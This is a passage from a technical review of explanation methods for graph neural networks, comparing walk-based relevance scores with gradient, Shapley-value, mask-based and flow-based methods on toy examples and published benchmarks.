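The normalized relevance measure of Xiong and colleagues gives these comparisons a common language, because it treats walk scores much like the probabilities of sequences of events. The relevance of a node at one position in the walk is a marginal relevance, because it sums over all possible nodes at the other positions. The joint relevance of nodes at several positions is the total for the walks that pass through all of them. Subgraph relevance is the joint relevance of being in $S$ at every position. A conditional relevance is the ratio of the two:

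$$R(A \mid B) = \frac{R(A, B)}{R(B)}$$

The ratio can show the direction of the dependence between $D$ and a leaf. On the dividing star, the walks with $a$ in the middle have a total relevance of 1/4, and those with nonzero relevance all start at $D$. Given that a walk has $a$ in the middle, the relevance of starting at $D$ is 1, because all of the signal at $a$ came from $D$. Given that a walk starts at $D$, the relevance of having $a$ in the middle is only 1/4, because most of the signal from $D$ went to other nodes.

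Negative scores limit the comparison with probabilities. Suppose the two walks through a node score 3 and −2. The node's marginal relevance is 1, so the walks' conditional relevances are 300% and −200%. If the scores were 3 and −2.9, the first walk's conditional relevance would be 3,000%. The definition sets the ratio to zero only when the denominator is exactly zero, so a small denominator can still produce a very large ratio.

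Xiong and colleagues also suggest an additive version that divides each walk's score equally among its positions. It is like equal-share pooling, except that a node visited twice gets two shares. On the dividing star, this version also gives the leaves credit. $D$ gets 9/16 and each leaf gets 7/48, the averages of their first-, middle- and last-node scores.

### Why subtracting walks is not deleting a node

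All these comparisons use walk scores computed from the activations of the full graph. Deleting a node can change the scores of the remaining walks, because the other nodes may divide their values differently, as on the dividing star, and ReLUs may switch on or off.

Bonneau and colleagues saw such a change in a model of NTL9, a protein fragment with 39 amino acids. They replaced leucine 30 with phenylalanine, a larger amino acid. This changed the scores of pairs that included position 30, but also of some pairs elsewhere in the protein. Subtracting the walks through leucine 30 could not have predicted the changes elsewhere.

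A ReLU can completely hide a decisive neighbour from walk scores. Suppose a neuron in $D$ receives 1 from $D$ and −2 from $a$. The sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and LRP passes no relevance back through the neuron. Subtracting the scores of walks through $a$ therefore predicts no change at this neuron, but deleting $a$ makes it output 1. Walk scores can underrate a neighbour that blocks a signal, as well as overrate one that relays it.

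The size of the difference in practice depends on the network. Xiong and colleagues removed groups of neurons from image networks, separately and together, and combined the outputs with the same formula as for "$a$ and $D$". They then measured how well the results correlated with the groups' joint relevance.

| Network and groups | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Small digit classifier, neurons in two layers | 0.95 |
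| Small digit classifier, neurons in three layers | 0.45 |
| VGG-16, channels | 0.53 |
| VGG-16, clusters of neurons | 0.40 |

Joint relevance did better than the three simpler measures tested, including the sum of ordinary LRP scores. But apart from the simplest case, the correlations are too low for a user to rely on a single comparison. The tests also did not use GNNs, where removing a node can change the connection strengths. In the dividing star, the formula gives 5/16 for the walks through $a$ and $D$, but 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for the outputs of new runs.

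Cancellation is another problem. A score of zero for "$a$ without $D$" may mean that no walk in the group has any relevance, as on the star, or that strong positive and negative walks cancel each other. The sum-product algorithm returns only the total, so its output doesn't distinguish these cases. Esders and colleagues avoid cancellation by taking the absolute value of each walk's score before adding. Their sums measure how much relevance passes through a pair of atoms, but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

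Two decisive nodes can also make each other's importance hard to detect. For example, suppose a graph has only two nodes, $D$ and $E$, joined by an edge, each with a self-loop and the feature 1. In each of two layers, every node takes the average of its own value and its neighbour's, and the readout averages the two final values. The output is 1, and either node alone would give the same output.

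| Comparison | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Walks that stay on the node | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Walks that visit the node | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Output lost if the user deletes the node | 0 | 0 |

Each of the eight walks has a score of 1/8, and six of them visit both nodes. If we count only the walks that stay on one node, both nodes seem unimportant, although either is enough for the full output. Subtracting the walks that avoid a node from the total makes both seem almost indispensable, although the model can do without either one. As with two redundant motifs, deleting one node at a time doesn't reveal the redundancy either. Finding such a pair in a larger graph requires testing nodes together, and a graph with 20 nodes has 190 pairs.

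## What tests have measured

The star example shows that credit can spread, but it doesn't show how far credit spreads in trained networks. Researchers have tested explanations of trained GNNs by comparing them with planted answers, the effects of deleting nodes, and known biology. Few of these tests used walk scores, and the most detailed results for a single decisive node come from node-level LRP.

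### One decisive node in a small graph

For their "needle" task, Higgins and colleagues generated graphs of eight nodes with one feature each. Most of the features were random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. One node, always the same one, had a strongly positive or negative value, and its sign determined the label. Their network had three layers, each of which summed the neighbours' features instead of averaging them, and it classified every test graph correctly.

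One comparison covered four methods on 20 test graphs. Plain gradients measure how fast the output changes with each feature. Integrated gradients average that rate along a path from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiply the average by the difference between the two inputs. GNNExplainer learns a mask that hides parts of the graph while preserving the prediction. LRP with the ε-rule works like the γ-rule with $\gamma = 0$, except that it adds a small constant to the denominator.

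| Method | Graphs in which the decisive node ranked first | Average share of absolute relevance on that node |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 100% | 27% |
| GNNExplainer | 90% | 17% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 65% |
| LRP | 70% | 65% |

An even split would give each node 12.5%, so GNNExplainer usually ranked the right node first by a small margin. LRP gave that node most of the relevance on average, but did not rank it first in six of the 20 graphs. With so few graphs, the 95% confidence interval for LRP's 70% success rate runs from about 46% to 88%.

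Some of the six misses may be due to how the nodes were ranked. Higgins and colleagues used absolute scores to find the top five nodes, but describe the top node only as the "highest-scoring" one. If they used signed scores to find it, a decisive node with a large negative score would count as a miss. This could affect LRP and integrated gradients, but not the other two methods, which gave no negative scores. By absolute score, all four methods placed the decisive node in the top five every time, although a random ranking would do so in 62.5% of graphs.

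The 35% of relevance that LRP assigned to other nodes isn't necessarily an error either. A GNN uses the same weights at every node, so it can distinguish the decisive node only by its connections or its unusual value. It probably responds to the noise as well. Suppose a model added up all eight features, with no message passing. The noise values have an average size of about 0.24, so a decisive node with the value 2 would receive about 2/(2 + 7 × 0.24), or 54%, of the absolute relevance. That is less than the 65% it received under LRP, even though no relevance would have spread along walks.

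The close match between LRP and integrated gradients is not independent confirmation. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two methods are equivalent for a network with one linear layer if LRP uses its basic rule. They also agree in deeper ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero, because scaling the input up from zero doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. The network in the needle task had biases, but the shares the two methods gave to each type of signal tested still differed by at most about one percentage point.

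These results are only indirect evidence about walk scores. Node-level LRP gives the same scores as first-node pooling, so the 65% corresponds to walks that start at the decisive node. It doesn't show how many of those walks go on to visit a neighbour. On the dividing star, the same measurement would give $D$ 100%, although 15/16 of the relevance belongs to walks that include a leaf.

### Different LRP rules

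In a separate comparison, Higgins and colleagues applied four LRP rules to one trained network for each type of signal. Besides the ε, γ and z⁺ rules, they tried the αβ rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately. The supplement gives the share of absolute relevance on the nodes that carried the signal:

| Signal | Even split | ε | γ | αβ | z⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle: 1 of 8 nodes | 12.5% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 23% |
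| Hub and its neighbours | – | 97% | 98% | 84% | 59% |
| Pathway: 5 of 12 nodes | 42% | 89% | 91% | 68% | 57% |
| Cascade: 5 of 12 nodes | 42% | 87% | 88% | 59% | 56% |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that no LRP variant reliably captures a signal at a single node. However, the network for this needle task was only 80% accurate, while the one in the first comparison was 100% accurate. The ε-rule gave the decisive node 65% of the relevance in the accurate network but only 16% in the other, a much larger difference than any between the rules. A network that misclassifies a fifth of the graphs has probably not learned to rely on the right node, so its explanations could be spread out because its predictions depend on many nodes.

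The z⁺ results for the other signals are weak evidence that ignoring negative contributions spreads relevance, or that relevance converges in the way Sixt and colleagues proved for long products of matrices. The version of the rule that Higgins and colleagues use also replaces negative inputs with zero. In about half the graphs, the nodes that carry the signal have negative features, so the rule may give them almost no relevance, whatever the network has learned. If the rule found nearly all of the signal in one class and little in the other, the average would be close to the 56–59% in the table.

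The hub task is even less informative about spreading, because it counts relevance on the neighbours as correct. In the first comparison, LRP placed 92% of absolute relevance on the hub and its neighbours, against 93% for integrated gradients, 77% for plain gradients and 68% for GNNExplainer. The label depended on a weighted sum in which the hub had a weight of 0.5 and a typical value of 0.8, while each neighbour had a weight of 1.2 and a typical value of 2. Each neighbour therefore typically contributed 2.4, six times the hub's 0.4. A method that wrongly moved the hub's relevance to its neighbours would get the same score.

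### Hub genes in a breast-cancer network

Higgins and colleagues then trained the same type of network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue. The nodes were proteins, the edges were known associations between them, and each node's feature was the activity of the corresponding gene. The network reached a balanced validation accuracy of 89.7%. The researchers examined four well-known cancer genes with many connections (TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC) and averaged the absolute scores of all genes at each distance from them.

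Integrated gradients gave all four hub genes a score of 0 and their direct neighbours average scores of 0.043 to 0.093. For BRCA1, LRP gave the gene 0, its direct neighbours 0.0010 and genes two steps away 0.0028. Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" pattern and interpret it as biological signal spread over neighbourhoods.

A neighbourhood signal could explain a low score for the hub, but neither it nor credit spreading easily explains a score of exactly zero. The scores are absolute values averaged over many samples, so a gene's average can be zero only if its score was zero, or nearly zero, in every sample. Multiplication by the input explains this better. LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give a node no relevance if its feature is 0. GNNExplainer, which also gave BRCA1 a score of 0, has nothing to mask at such a node. Plain gradients, which don't multiply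 by the input, gave ESR1 and TP53 scores more than ten times the average for their neighbourhoods.

The adding star shows the same pattern when $D$ has the feature 0 and each leaf has the feature 1. The output is 18.

| Measure | D | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10 | 6 |
| Node-level LRP | 0 | 6 |
| Relevance of walks that visit the node | 15 | 8 |
| Output lost if the user deletes the node | 15 | 8 |

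$D$ matters most here because it relays the leaves' values. Node-level LRP assigns relevance only to the nodes where those values started, but the walk scores show the role of $D$. If the hub genes relayed values as $D$ does, GNN-LRP might have found them even though node-level LRP did not.

Higgins and colleagues don't report the four genes' input values, which would help settle the question. Inactive genes are unlikely to explain the scores, since many breast tumours have high ESR1 activity. Missing measurements that the software filled in with zeros would produce the same scores.

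A zero input would explain the hole in the middle of the pattern but not the higher scores around it. Those higher scores are also inconsistent. With LRP, the average score inside the neighbourhood of ESR1 was 2.9 times the average outside, but for BRCA1 the ratio was only 0.64. With both LRP and integrated gradients, a randomly chosen gene from any of the four neighbourhoods was more likely to score below a randomly chosen outside gene than above it. Where the average was higher inside the neighbourhood, a few very high scores must have raised it.

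The number of connections may also contribute. Higgins and colleagues used the pattern to build a hub score, which compares the average relevance of genes one and two steps from a given gene with the average for genes farther away. With integrated gradients, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a gene's number of connections. The score leaves out the hub's own relevance, so a high rank for TP53 reflects the relevance of the genes around it and doesn't show that the explanation identified TP53 itself.

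The study can't show whether the hub genes were decisive nodes that were given too little importance or nodes that the network hardly used. No correct explanation was known in advance, and Higgins and colleagues didn't delete the hubs to see whether the predictions changed. A gene that helps to cause cancer may be of little use to a network that only has to recognise a tumour.

### Adding and deleting nodes in order

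Earlier tests of walk scores were more favourable. In 2020, Schnake and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph. In one kind, new nodes were more likely to attach to well-connected nodes, which creates hubs; in the other, to poorly connected ones. In a 20-node graph of the first kind, the strongest walks stayed at or passed through the best-connected node. This is reassuring because hubs distinguish the two kinds of graph, but it is a single example. Many of the walks through the hub also include its neighbours, and Schnake and colleagues did not measure how much relevance those walks received.

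They also ran a larger test called node-flipping, with two tasks. In the activation task, they started with an empty graph and repeatedly added the node that, according to the explanation, would raise the output most. In the pruning task, they started with the full graph and repeatedly removed the node that should change the output least. They ran the network on the new graph after each step and averaged the results over the sequence. GNN-LRP chose nodes by comparing subgraph relevances, while node-level methods added up node scores.

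| Network and task | GNN-LRP | Node-level LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, GCN: activation (higher is better) | 2.72 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| Artificial graphs, GCN: pruning (lower is better) | 1.93 | 2.55 | 2.10 | 3.39 |
| Artificial graphs, GIN: activation | 3.92 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Artificial graphs, GIN: pruning | 2.85 | 3.20 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Sentiment of sentences: activation | 20.05 | 19.58 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
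| Sentiment of sentences: pruning | 20.12 | 21.16 | 20.37 | 22.89 |

GNN-LRP scored best in 13 of 14 cases across seven networks and both tasks, counting ties with GNN-GI on the molecular networks. GNNExplainer did slightly better on the activation task for the sentiment network. The gap between GNN-LRP and node-level LRP is the most useful result here because it indicates roughly how much predictive information first-node pooling discards.

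But node-flipping can miss credit spreading altogether, because it depends only on the order of the nodes. In the dividing star with its original features, $D$ has a subgraph relevance of 1/16 and each leaf has 0, so GNN-LRP adds $D$ first. In the pruning task, removing a leaf lowers the subgraph relevance by 5/16 and removing $D$ lowers it by 1, so GNN-LRP removes the leaves first. Both orders are the best possible, so the 5/16 that each leaf wrongly appears to contribute doesn't worsen the method's score.

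The choice of networks also suited walk scores. For the artificial graphs, Schnake and colleagues used connection strengths that didn't depend on how many neighbours a node had. Removing a node therefore left the other connections unchanged, as in the adding star, where subtracting walks gives the correct answer. Of the seven networks, only the sentiment network scaled its connections by the number of neighbours, which is what causes the error in the dividing star. It was also the only network on which GNN-LRP lost a task, though one narrow loss doesn't establish a pattern.

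### Finding infection chains

In some applications the correct answer is itself a route. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues simulated infections among 1,000 people. They infected 2% at the start, and in each of four time steps every infected person had a 0.6 probability of infecting each contact. They then trained a four-layer network to predict who would be infected at the end. It was 82.51% accurate, close to the 83.1% they got by running the simulation repeatedly with full knowledge of its rules. This suggests that the network had learned nearly everything it could.

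One test measured whether the strongest walks to each infected person included the chain of people through whom the infection had arrived. The top five walks contained it with 94.22% recall, nearly as often as a list based on repeated simulations. Two methods that built routes from high-scoring edges did clearly worse. In one example with three possible chains, the three strongest walks were those chains, and the actual chain ranked first.

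This is good evidence that walk scores can recover routes in a large graph, but it is little evidence about credit spreading, because everyone on the chain belongs in the answer. Recall also does not penalise wrong walks. If only one chain is correct, at least four of the top five walks differ from the recorded chain, though some may be routes the infection could have taken. A reader who marked everyone on all five walks could therefore mark many people who played no part.

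The search for the strongest walks was approximate, so the result depends on the search as well as the scores. Later, He and colleagues described a simple way to calculate relevant paths exactly. In their experiments, it outperformed Xiong and colleagues' approximation.

### Finding a planted motif

Xiong and colleagues also tested their search on BA-2motif, the benchmark of houses and cycles, where five of each graph's 25 nodes form the motif. Their three-layer network classified all the test graphs correctly. They scored edges by highest-walk pooling, then counted how many of the top-ranked edges were needed to recover the whole motif. Their method needed fewer edges than integrated gradients, plain gradients, GNNExplainer and a version of GNN-LRP that scored edges in the first layer only.

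This test scores each edge by its highest-scoring walk, so it can miss importance that spreads to irrelevant edges. An edge outside the motif doesn't lower the explanation's test score as long as its strongest walk scores lower than those of the motif's edges, however many weaker walks cross it. The planted answer may also be wrong for one class, as Müller and colleagues found for their own network.

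The appendix offers a closer look at the walks themselves. To check their exact search, Xiong and colleagues listed the 100 strongest routes through individual neurons for one graph of each class, ranked by absolute relevance. The motif's nodes can be identified from the connections in the lists, which makes it possible to sort the routes by where they go:

| Nodes on the route | Graph with a cycle | Graph with a house |
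|---|---|---|
| Only nodes in the motif | 72 | 44 |
| Only nodes outside the motif | 22 | 54 |
| Both | 6 | 2 |

Any credit that spread from the motif to its surroundings would appear in the last row, where all eight routes start at the node that links the motif to the rest of the graph. Most of the relevance outside the motif is on routes that never touch the motif, so it can't have spread from there. The network may have responded to other parts of the graph that resemble the motif.

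In the cycle graph, all five edges of the motif lie on routes with the highest score, about 0.130, while the highest-scoring route outside it scores 0.101. Ranking edges by these scores would recover the motif perfectly, even though 28 of the 100 routes visit nodes outside it. The edge test could therefore give a perfect result for an explanation that looks untidy when drawn.

These lists cover only two graphs, and they omit most of the routes through neurons that add up to a walk's score, because those routes are individually too weak to appear. They also can't show credit spreading inside the motif. If the network relied mainly on one node of the cycle, routes through the other four nodes would still count as correct.

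### A direct test of spreading

None of these tests directly measures how much of a decisive node's relevance lies on walks with neighbours that the model doesn't need. Newer benchmarks don't either. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) scores edges and node features rather than walks. It evaluated eight explanation methods on ten tasks, using about two million explanations and no planted answers. No method was best at everything, and several widely used ones gave stable explanations that matched the model's behaviour poorly.

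Their measure of faithfulness would also miss many superfluous neighbours. It removes edges in order of importance until the prediction changes, and checks how often the output falls faster than under random removal. Edges ranked below that point don't affect the result, so an explanation can give them any amount of undeserved relevance as long as they stay below it.

A direct test would need a network whose decisive node is known and whose predictions stay the same when the neighbours are deleted. Researchers could then add up the relevance of all walks that include those neighbours. They could adapt the needle task by using a network that divides by the number of neighbours and checking that the noise doesn't affect its predictions. With eight nodes and three layers, a graph has at most $8^4 = 4{,}096$ walks, few enough to score every one.

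## When another explanation method is preferable

Walk scores describe routes through the graph, but many users want to know something else, such as whether a node's features carried the evidence, whether the output depends on the node being there, or which small part of the graph is enough for the prediction. Users can often answer these questions directly, without a pooling rule, with methods that don't use walks.

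### Which node's features carry the evidence?

In the dividing star, the nodes share out their values without losing any, so the output is the sum of the four starting features:

$$f = x_D + x_a + x_b + x_c$$

Raising any feature by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, so the plain gradient is 1 for every node. The gradient measures how the output would change if a feature changed, not which features produced this output.

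Three other methods take the actual features into account:

- Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature. $D$ gets 1 × 1 = 1 and each leaf gets 1 × 0 = 0.
- Integrated gradients use the average gradient on the way from a baseline input to the actual one.
- Feature occlusion sets a node's features to zero, leaves the node and its connections in place, and runs the model again. The node's score is the fall in the output.

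For a baseline $x'$ and an actual input $x$, the formula for integrated gradients is

$$\mathrm{IG}_v = (x_v - x'_v) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. With a baseline of zero, all three methods give $D$ the whole output of the dividing star and the leaves nothing.

They agree because the star's network is linear. Suppose instead that a model adds two features but never outputs more than 1, so that $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, and both features are 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either feature has no effect, and gradient times input gives both a score of 0. Occlusion also gives both 0, because either feature alone is enough for the full output. Integrated gradients gives each 1/2, because the output rises during the first half of the path.

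In practice, the extra computation in integrated gradients may not improve explanations much. Nerini and colleagues adapted their faithfulness test to feature scores by replacing features with values from nodes that had a different prediction, instead of removing edges. For node classification, gradient times input and integrated gradients both scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while plain gradients scored 0.61. Gradient times input took at most about 0.03 seconds per explanation on any task, while integrated gradients took up to 1.3 seconds. Nerini and colleagues therefore recommend gradient times input as the default. However, their networks had only two layers, so the gap in faithfulness could be larger in deeper ones.

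The weak result for plain gradients fits the star but conflicts with the needle task of Higgins and colleagues, where plain gradients ranked the decisive node first in every graph. Unlike a linear network, a network with ReLUs can respond more steeply at a node with an unusual value, which would help plain gradients find it. Success on one model is therefore a poor reason to trust plain gradients on another.

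Integrated gradients assume continuous data, but graphs are discrete, as Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. Halfway between the baseline and the real molecule, for example, an atom might be half nitrogen and half nothing. The paper's version of the method for graphs highlighted important features better than the original on three real datasets.

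None of these methods is suitable when a node is decisive because of its position, as $D$ is in the adding star when all features are 1. Like first-node pooling, they credit each node only for its own features.

### What would change if the node were gone?

The direct way to answer this question is to delete the node and its edges, let the model recalculate its connection strengths, and run it again. This takes one run per node and gives the right answer for any single node, but it can miss nodes that matter as a group, such as the leaves of the adding star when any output above 5 counts as a "yes".

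Shapley values over such runs address this, because they average over the orders in which nodes could join. In the adding star, $D$ produces an output of 1 by itself, and each of the three leaves adds 3 once both it and $D$ are present. Whichever of the two joins second gets the 3, so on average each leaf gets 1.5 and $D$ gets 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.5.

| Measure | Dividing: D | Dividing: each leaf | Adding: D | Adding: each leaf |
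|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients or occlusion | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output lost after one deletion | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Shapley value over new runs | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

With the threshold of 5, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the Shapley values are 1/2 for $D$ and 1/6 for each leaf. Deleting one leaf at a time would give every leaf a value of 0.

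The drawback is that exact Shapley values require a run for every set of nodes, which means 16 runs for the star but more than a million for a graph of 20 nodes. SubgraphX, a method that looks for important subgraphs, estimates Shapley values from samples and uses a tree search to decide which subgraphs to examine. Gui and colleagues note that this search has to proceed step by step, so it is hard to run in parallel. SubgraphX also doesn't automatically exclude unnecessary neighbours. On the dividing star, the subgraphs $\{D\}$ and $\{D, a\}$ both have a value of 1, so only a preference for small subgraphs would leave out $a$.

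The result also depends on how the method removes a node. GraphSHAP-IQ, another Shapley-based method, replaces a node's features with a baseline and keeps its connections. On the adding star with a baseline of zero, this gives $D$ 10 and the leaves 0, while deleting nodes gives $D$ 5.5 and the leaves 1.5. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, warn that the two procedures explain different functions, so an exact calculation for one can be wrong for the other.

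Their benchmark contains 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks with simple rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron. When a molecule has a single boron atom, that atom is a decisive node by construction. Deleting atoms, however, can leave fragments unlike any molecule in the training data. To check what their models relied on, Proszewska and colleagues instead replaced the important atoms with carbon, which keeps the number of atoms and bonds the same. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms:

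| Task | F1 with original atoms | F1 after replacement with carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Contains boron | 99.8% | 0% |
| Contains phosphorus | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Contains an indole (two fused rings) | 99.3% | 8.6% |
| Contains a pattern known to disrupt drug screens | 94.0% | 39.6% |

For boron and phosphorus, the test confirms that the model depends on the expected atoms. For the patterns that disrupt drug screens, the model keeps much of its accuracy, so it probably uses other information as well.

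Unnatural inputs may be less harmful than people fear, at least for simple rules. The same type of model was 98–100% accurate at finding halogens, boron, phosphorus and indoles in molecules built from random atoms, many of them chemically impossible. But those molecules either contained a complete pattern or didn't, whereas deleting one atom from a ring leaves a partial pattern, which the model may classify less accurately.

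Exact Shapley values don't always match the planted rule either. Proszewska and colleagues calculated them for 22 to 100 small molecules per task by deleting atoms and rerunning the trained model. The values identified the right atoms almost perfectly on the simplest tasks, but much less well for large rings and for the patterns that disrupt drug screens. In one molecule, a random atom in the pattern had only a 10% chance of ranking above a random atom outside it. The values may still describe the model correctly, since they are calculated from its outputs. The model may have learned something other than the rule, or may respond oddly to molecules with atoms missing.

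### What small part is enough?

GNNExplainer is designed for this question. As *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it, the method looks for the small selection of edges and features that shares the most information with the prediction. If $M$ stands for that selection, the quantity to maximise is

$$H(Y) - H(Y \mid M)$$

where $Y$ is the prediction and $H$ measures uncertainty. Since $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the selection, the method is looking for the part of the graph that leaves the model most certain of its answer. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge or feature, and adjusts it in small steps.

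If a user selects whole nodes and reruns the model, $D$ alone is enough for the dividing star. A mask that multiplies the existing connection strengths can give a different answer. Keeping only the self-loop of $D$ leaves an output of 1/16, because the mask blocks the value sent to the leaves instead of returning it to $D$. The method may therefore keep the leaves too. He and Mishne show that, under certain conditions, a rule based on the sign of each edge's gradient approximates GNNExplainer. Every connection in the dividing star has a positive gradient, so a rule that kept all edges with positive gradients would keep the entire graph.

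Intermediate mask values can also introduce evidence that was not in the original graph, a problem Xiong and colleagues mention in their work on subgraphs. An edge with 30% of its normal strength may not occur in any training graph, and the model may respond to that unusual strength. PGExplainer reduces the problem by training a small predictor whose mask values are closer to 0 or 1.

A more basic limitation is that a sufficient part need not contain all the evidence. If a film review contains two words of praise and either is enough for a positive prediction, a mask can keep one and drop the other. Gui and colleagues suggest that this happens in Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences converted to graphs. One or two keywords may be enough for a prediction there, but changing it requires removing many words. RC-Explainer, which builds a subgraph from nothing, was better than FlowX at finding sufficient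 parts of these sentences but poor at finding everything the predictions depended on.

Higgins and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a group of nodes carried the signal. GNNExplainer always ranked a correct node first but placed only 50% of its relevance on the group, compared with 72% for LRP and integrated gradients. They conclude that GNNExplainer is better at finding a subset that preserves the prediction than at finding the whole pathway.

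GNNExplainer's edge scores did badly in tests by Nerini and colleagues. For node classification, the edge scores reached only 0.54 on their measure of faithfulness, barely above chance, while the feature scores reached 0.90. Nerini and colleagues also advise running GNNExplainer several times, because it can give different results on the same input.

A user who wants the smallest change that reverses a prediction can use CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for the fewest edges to remove. On the adding star with a threshold of 5, there are three equally good answers, because cutting off any two of the three leaves changes "yes" to "no". The method's choice among them is not evidence that one leaf matters more than another.

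### Which route did the signal take?

Walks remain the right unit of explanation when the question is whether the network combined two words or atoms or used them separately. Node scores can show that both matter, but can't distinguish these two cases.

Negation is a good example. Schnake and colleagues used a film review containing "didn't like" to compare a two-layer GNN with a model that ignores word order and grammar. The simpler model counted "like" as positive. In the GNN, the walks connecting "didn't" and "like" contributed to a negative judgement. A node score could have marked "like" as negative, but it wouldn't have shown that negation was the reason.

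Walks also helped explain why the GNN misjudged a sarcastic sentence as positive. The strongest walks covered only short phrases such as "more entertained", and none connected the words that together made the sentence sarcastic. This suggests a fault in how the network combined information, which a list of important words might not have revealed.

Schnake and colleagues used the same idea to follow features through the layers of VGG-16, an image network known to recognise dumbbells partly by the arm holding them. The walks showed that the earlier blocks of layers detected the arm and the dumbbell separately, and that the last block combined them near the wrist. An ordinary heatmap would show that both mattered, but not where the network combined them.

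Walk-based explanations suit molecules best when the relevant group of atoms is small. The nitro group and carbon ring that indicate mutagenicity have a joint effect that single-atom scores don't capture. But a walk in a three-layer network has only four positions, so it can't cover all nine atoms in the rings of an indole. For a group that large, the user needs subgraph relevance or a test that removes the whole group.

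Scoring pairs of atoms doesn't solve this problem. Under the rule "this molecule contains an indole", all nine atoms of the indole must be present, and no smaller set has any value. Proszewska and colleagues point out that a method limited to pairs must still spread the credit over 36 pairs whose true joint effect is zero. Credit spreads along walks in a similar way, because in both cases the units of the explanation are smaller than the structure that caused the prediction.

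Gui and colleagues built a benchmark for the route question. Each graph is a road map with 20 junctions, where cars and bicycles cross the busiest junction along known routes, and the network predicts which kind of traffic has more routes. They measured the smallest share of edges or walks that an explanation could select and still cover every true route. Methods that score walks needed a smaller share than methods that score edges. However, the comparison favours walks because a graph has more walks than edges. On the star, for example, selecting three walks uses 11% of the 28 walks, while selecting three connections uses 30% of the ten.

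### Do FlowX and FSX avoid credit spreading?

FlowX reruns the model after each connection it cuts, so it doesn't depend on an LRP rule or a choice of $\gamma$. It can also measure changes that walk scores from a single run miss, such as a ReLU switching on. But it divides each measured change equally among the broken walks, so it can give credit to walks that contributed nothing.

Suppose the first cut on the dividing star removes the self-loop of $a$ in the second layer. This breaks $Daa$, which carried 1/8 of the output, and $aaa$, which carried nothing. The output falls by 1/8, so FlowX gives each walk 1/16. Averaging over all possible orders of cuts, with the other connection strengths fixed, gives these scores:

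| Walk | GNN-LRP | FlowX before training |
|---|---|---|
| DDD, DDa | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Daa, DaD | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| aaa, aaD | 0 | 0.021 |
| aDD, aDa, aDb, aDc | 0 | 0.006 |

The walks for $b$ and $c$ have the same scores. In total, 20% of the credit goes to walks that start at a leaf, where there was no signal. Even $aaa$, which never visits $D$, gets a positive score. So FlowX still spreads credit here and adds a new form of spreading. Its later training step learns one weight for each position in the order of cuts and uses the same weights for every walk, so it can favour early or late cuts but can't correct $aaa$ individually.

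FlowX also requires a lot of computation. The two-layer star has 20 connections to cut, and cutting them in the 50 random orders that Gui and colleagues use takes 1,000 evaluations of the model.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FSX*, combine message flows with deletion. Their method weakens one message at a time, meaning the value that one node sends another in one layer, and records how much the output changes. It keeps the 20% of messages with the largest effects, and the nodes they connect form a key subgraph. Within this subgraph, the method calculates a variant of the Shapley value in which a set of nodes $S$ has the value

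$$\nu(S) = g(I(S)) \cdot f(G[S])$$

Here $f(G[S])$ is the model's output when only the nodes in $S$ remain. $I(S)$ is the sum of the effects of the selected messages between those nodes, and $g$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as $I(S)$ grows.

On the dividing star, blocking any of the four messages that $D$ sends in the first layer, including the one to itself, lowers the output by 1/4. No other message has an effect that large. These four are 20% of the 20 messages, so the key subgraph is the whole star.

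The model's output is 1 both for $D$ alone and for $D$ with $a$, but $I(S)$ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If $g$ has its midpoint at 1/2 and a temperature (which sets how gradually it rises) of 1/4, the value rises from 0.27 to 0.50. FSX therefore gives $a$ credit for a connection that the output doesn't need. The final scores are about 0.69 for $D$ and 0.16 for each leaf. Without $g$, they would be 1 and 0, so all of the spreading to the leaves comes from this factor, which is meant to include message flows.

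Feng and colleagues report that FSX gives better results and runs faster than FlowX, GNNExplainer and two other methods on four datasets, but they did not compare it with GNN-LRP or SubgraphX. Their tests remove or keep the highest-ranked nodes, so the tests may miss superfluous neighbours that rank below the decisive node. Ordinary Shapley values are easier to interpret for questions about deletion. FSX also gives less detail about routes than walk scores do, because a message from $D$ to $a$ in the first layer belongs to both $Daa$ and $DaD$.

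### A procedure for checking highlighted neighbours

There are good reasons to use more than one method. Proszewska and colleagues tested how well node scores found a pattern when it was present, and how often they correctly singled out no atom when it was absent. The table gives averages over their tasks:

| Method | Pattern present: chance that a pattern atom outranks another atom | Pattern absent: molecules with no atom singled out |
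|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 85% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 83% | 54% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 39% |
| FlowX | 77% | 70% |
| SubgraphX | 74% | 94% |
| GNNExplainer | 67% | 68% |

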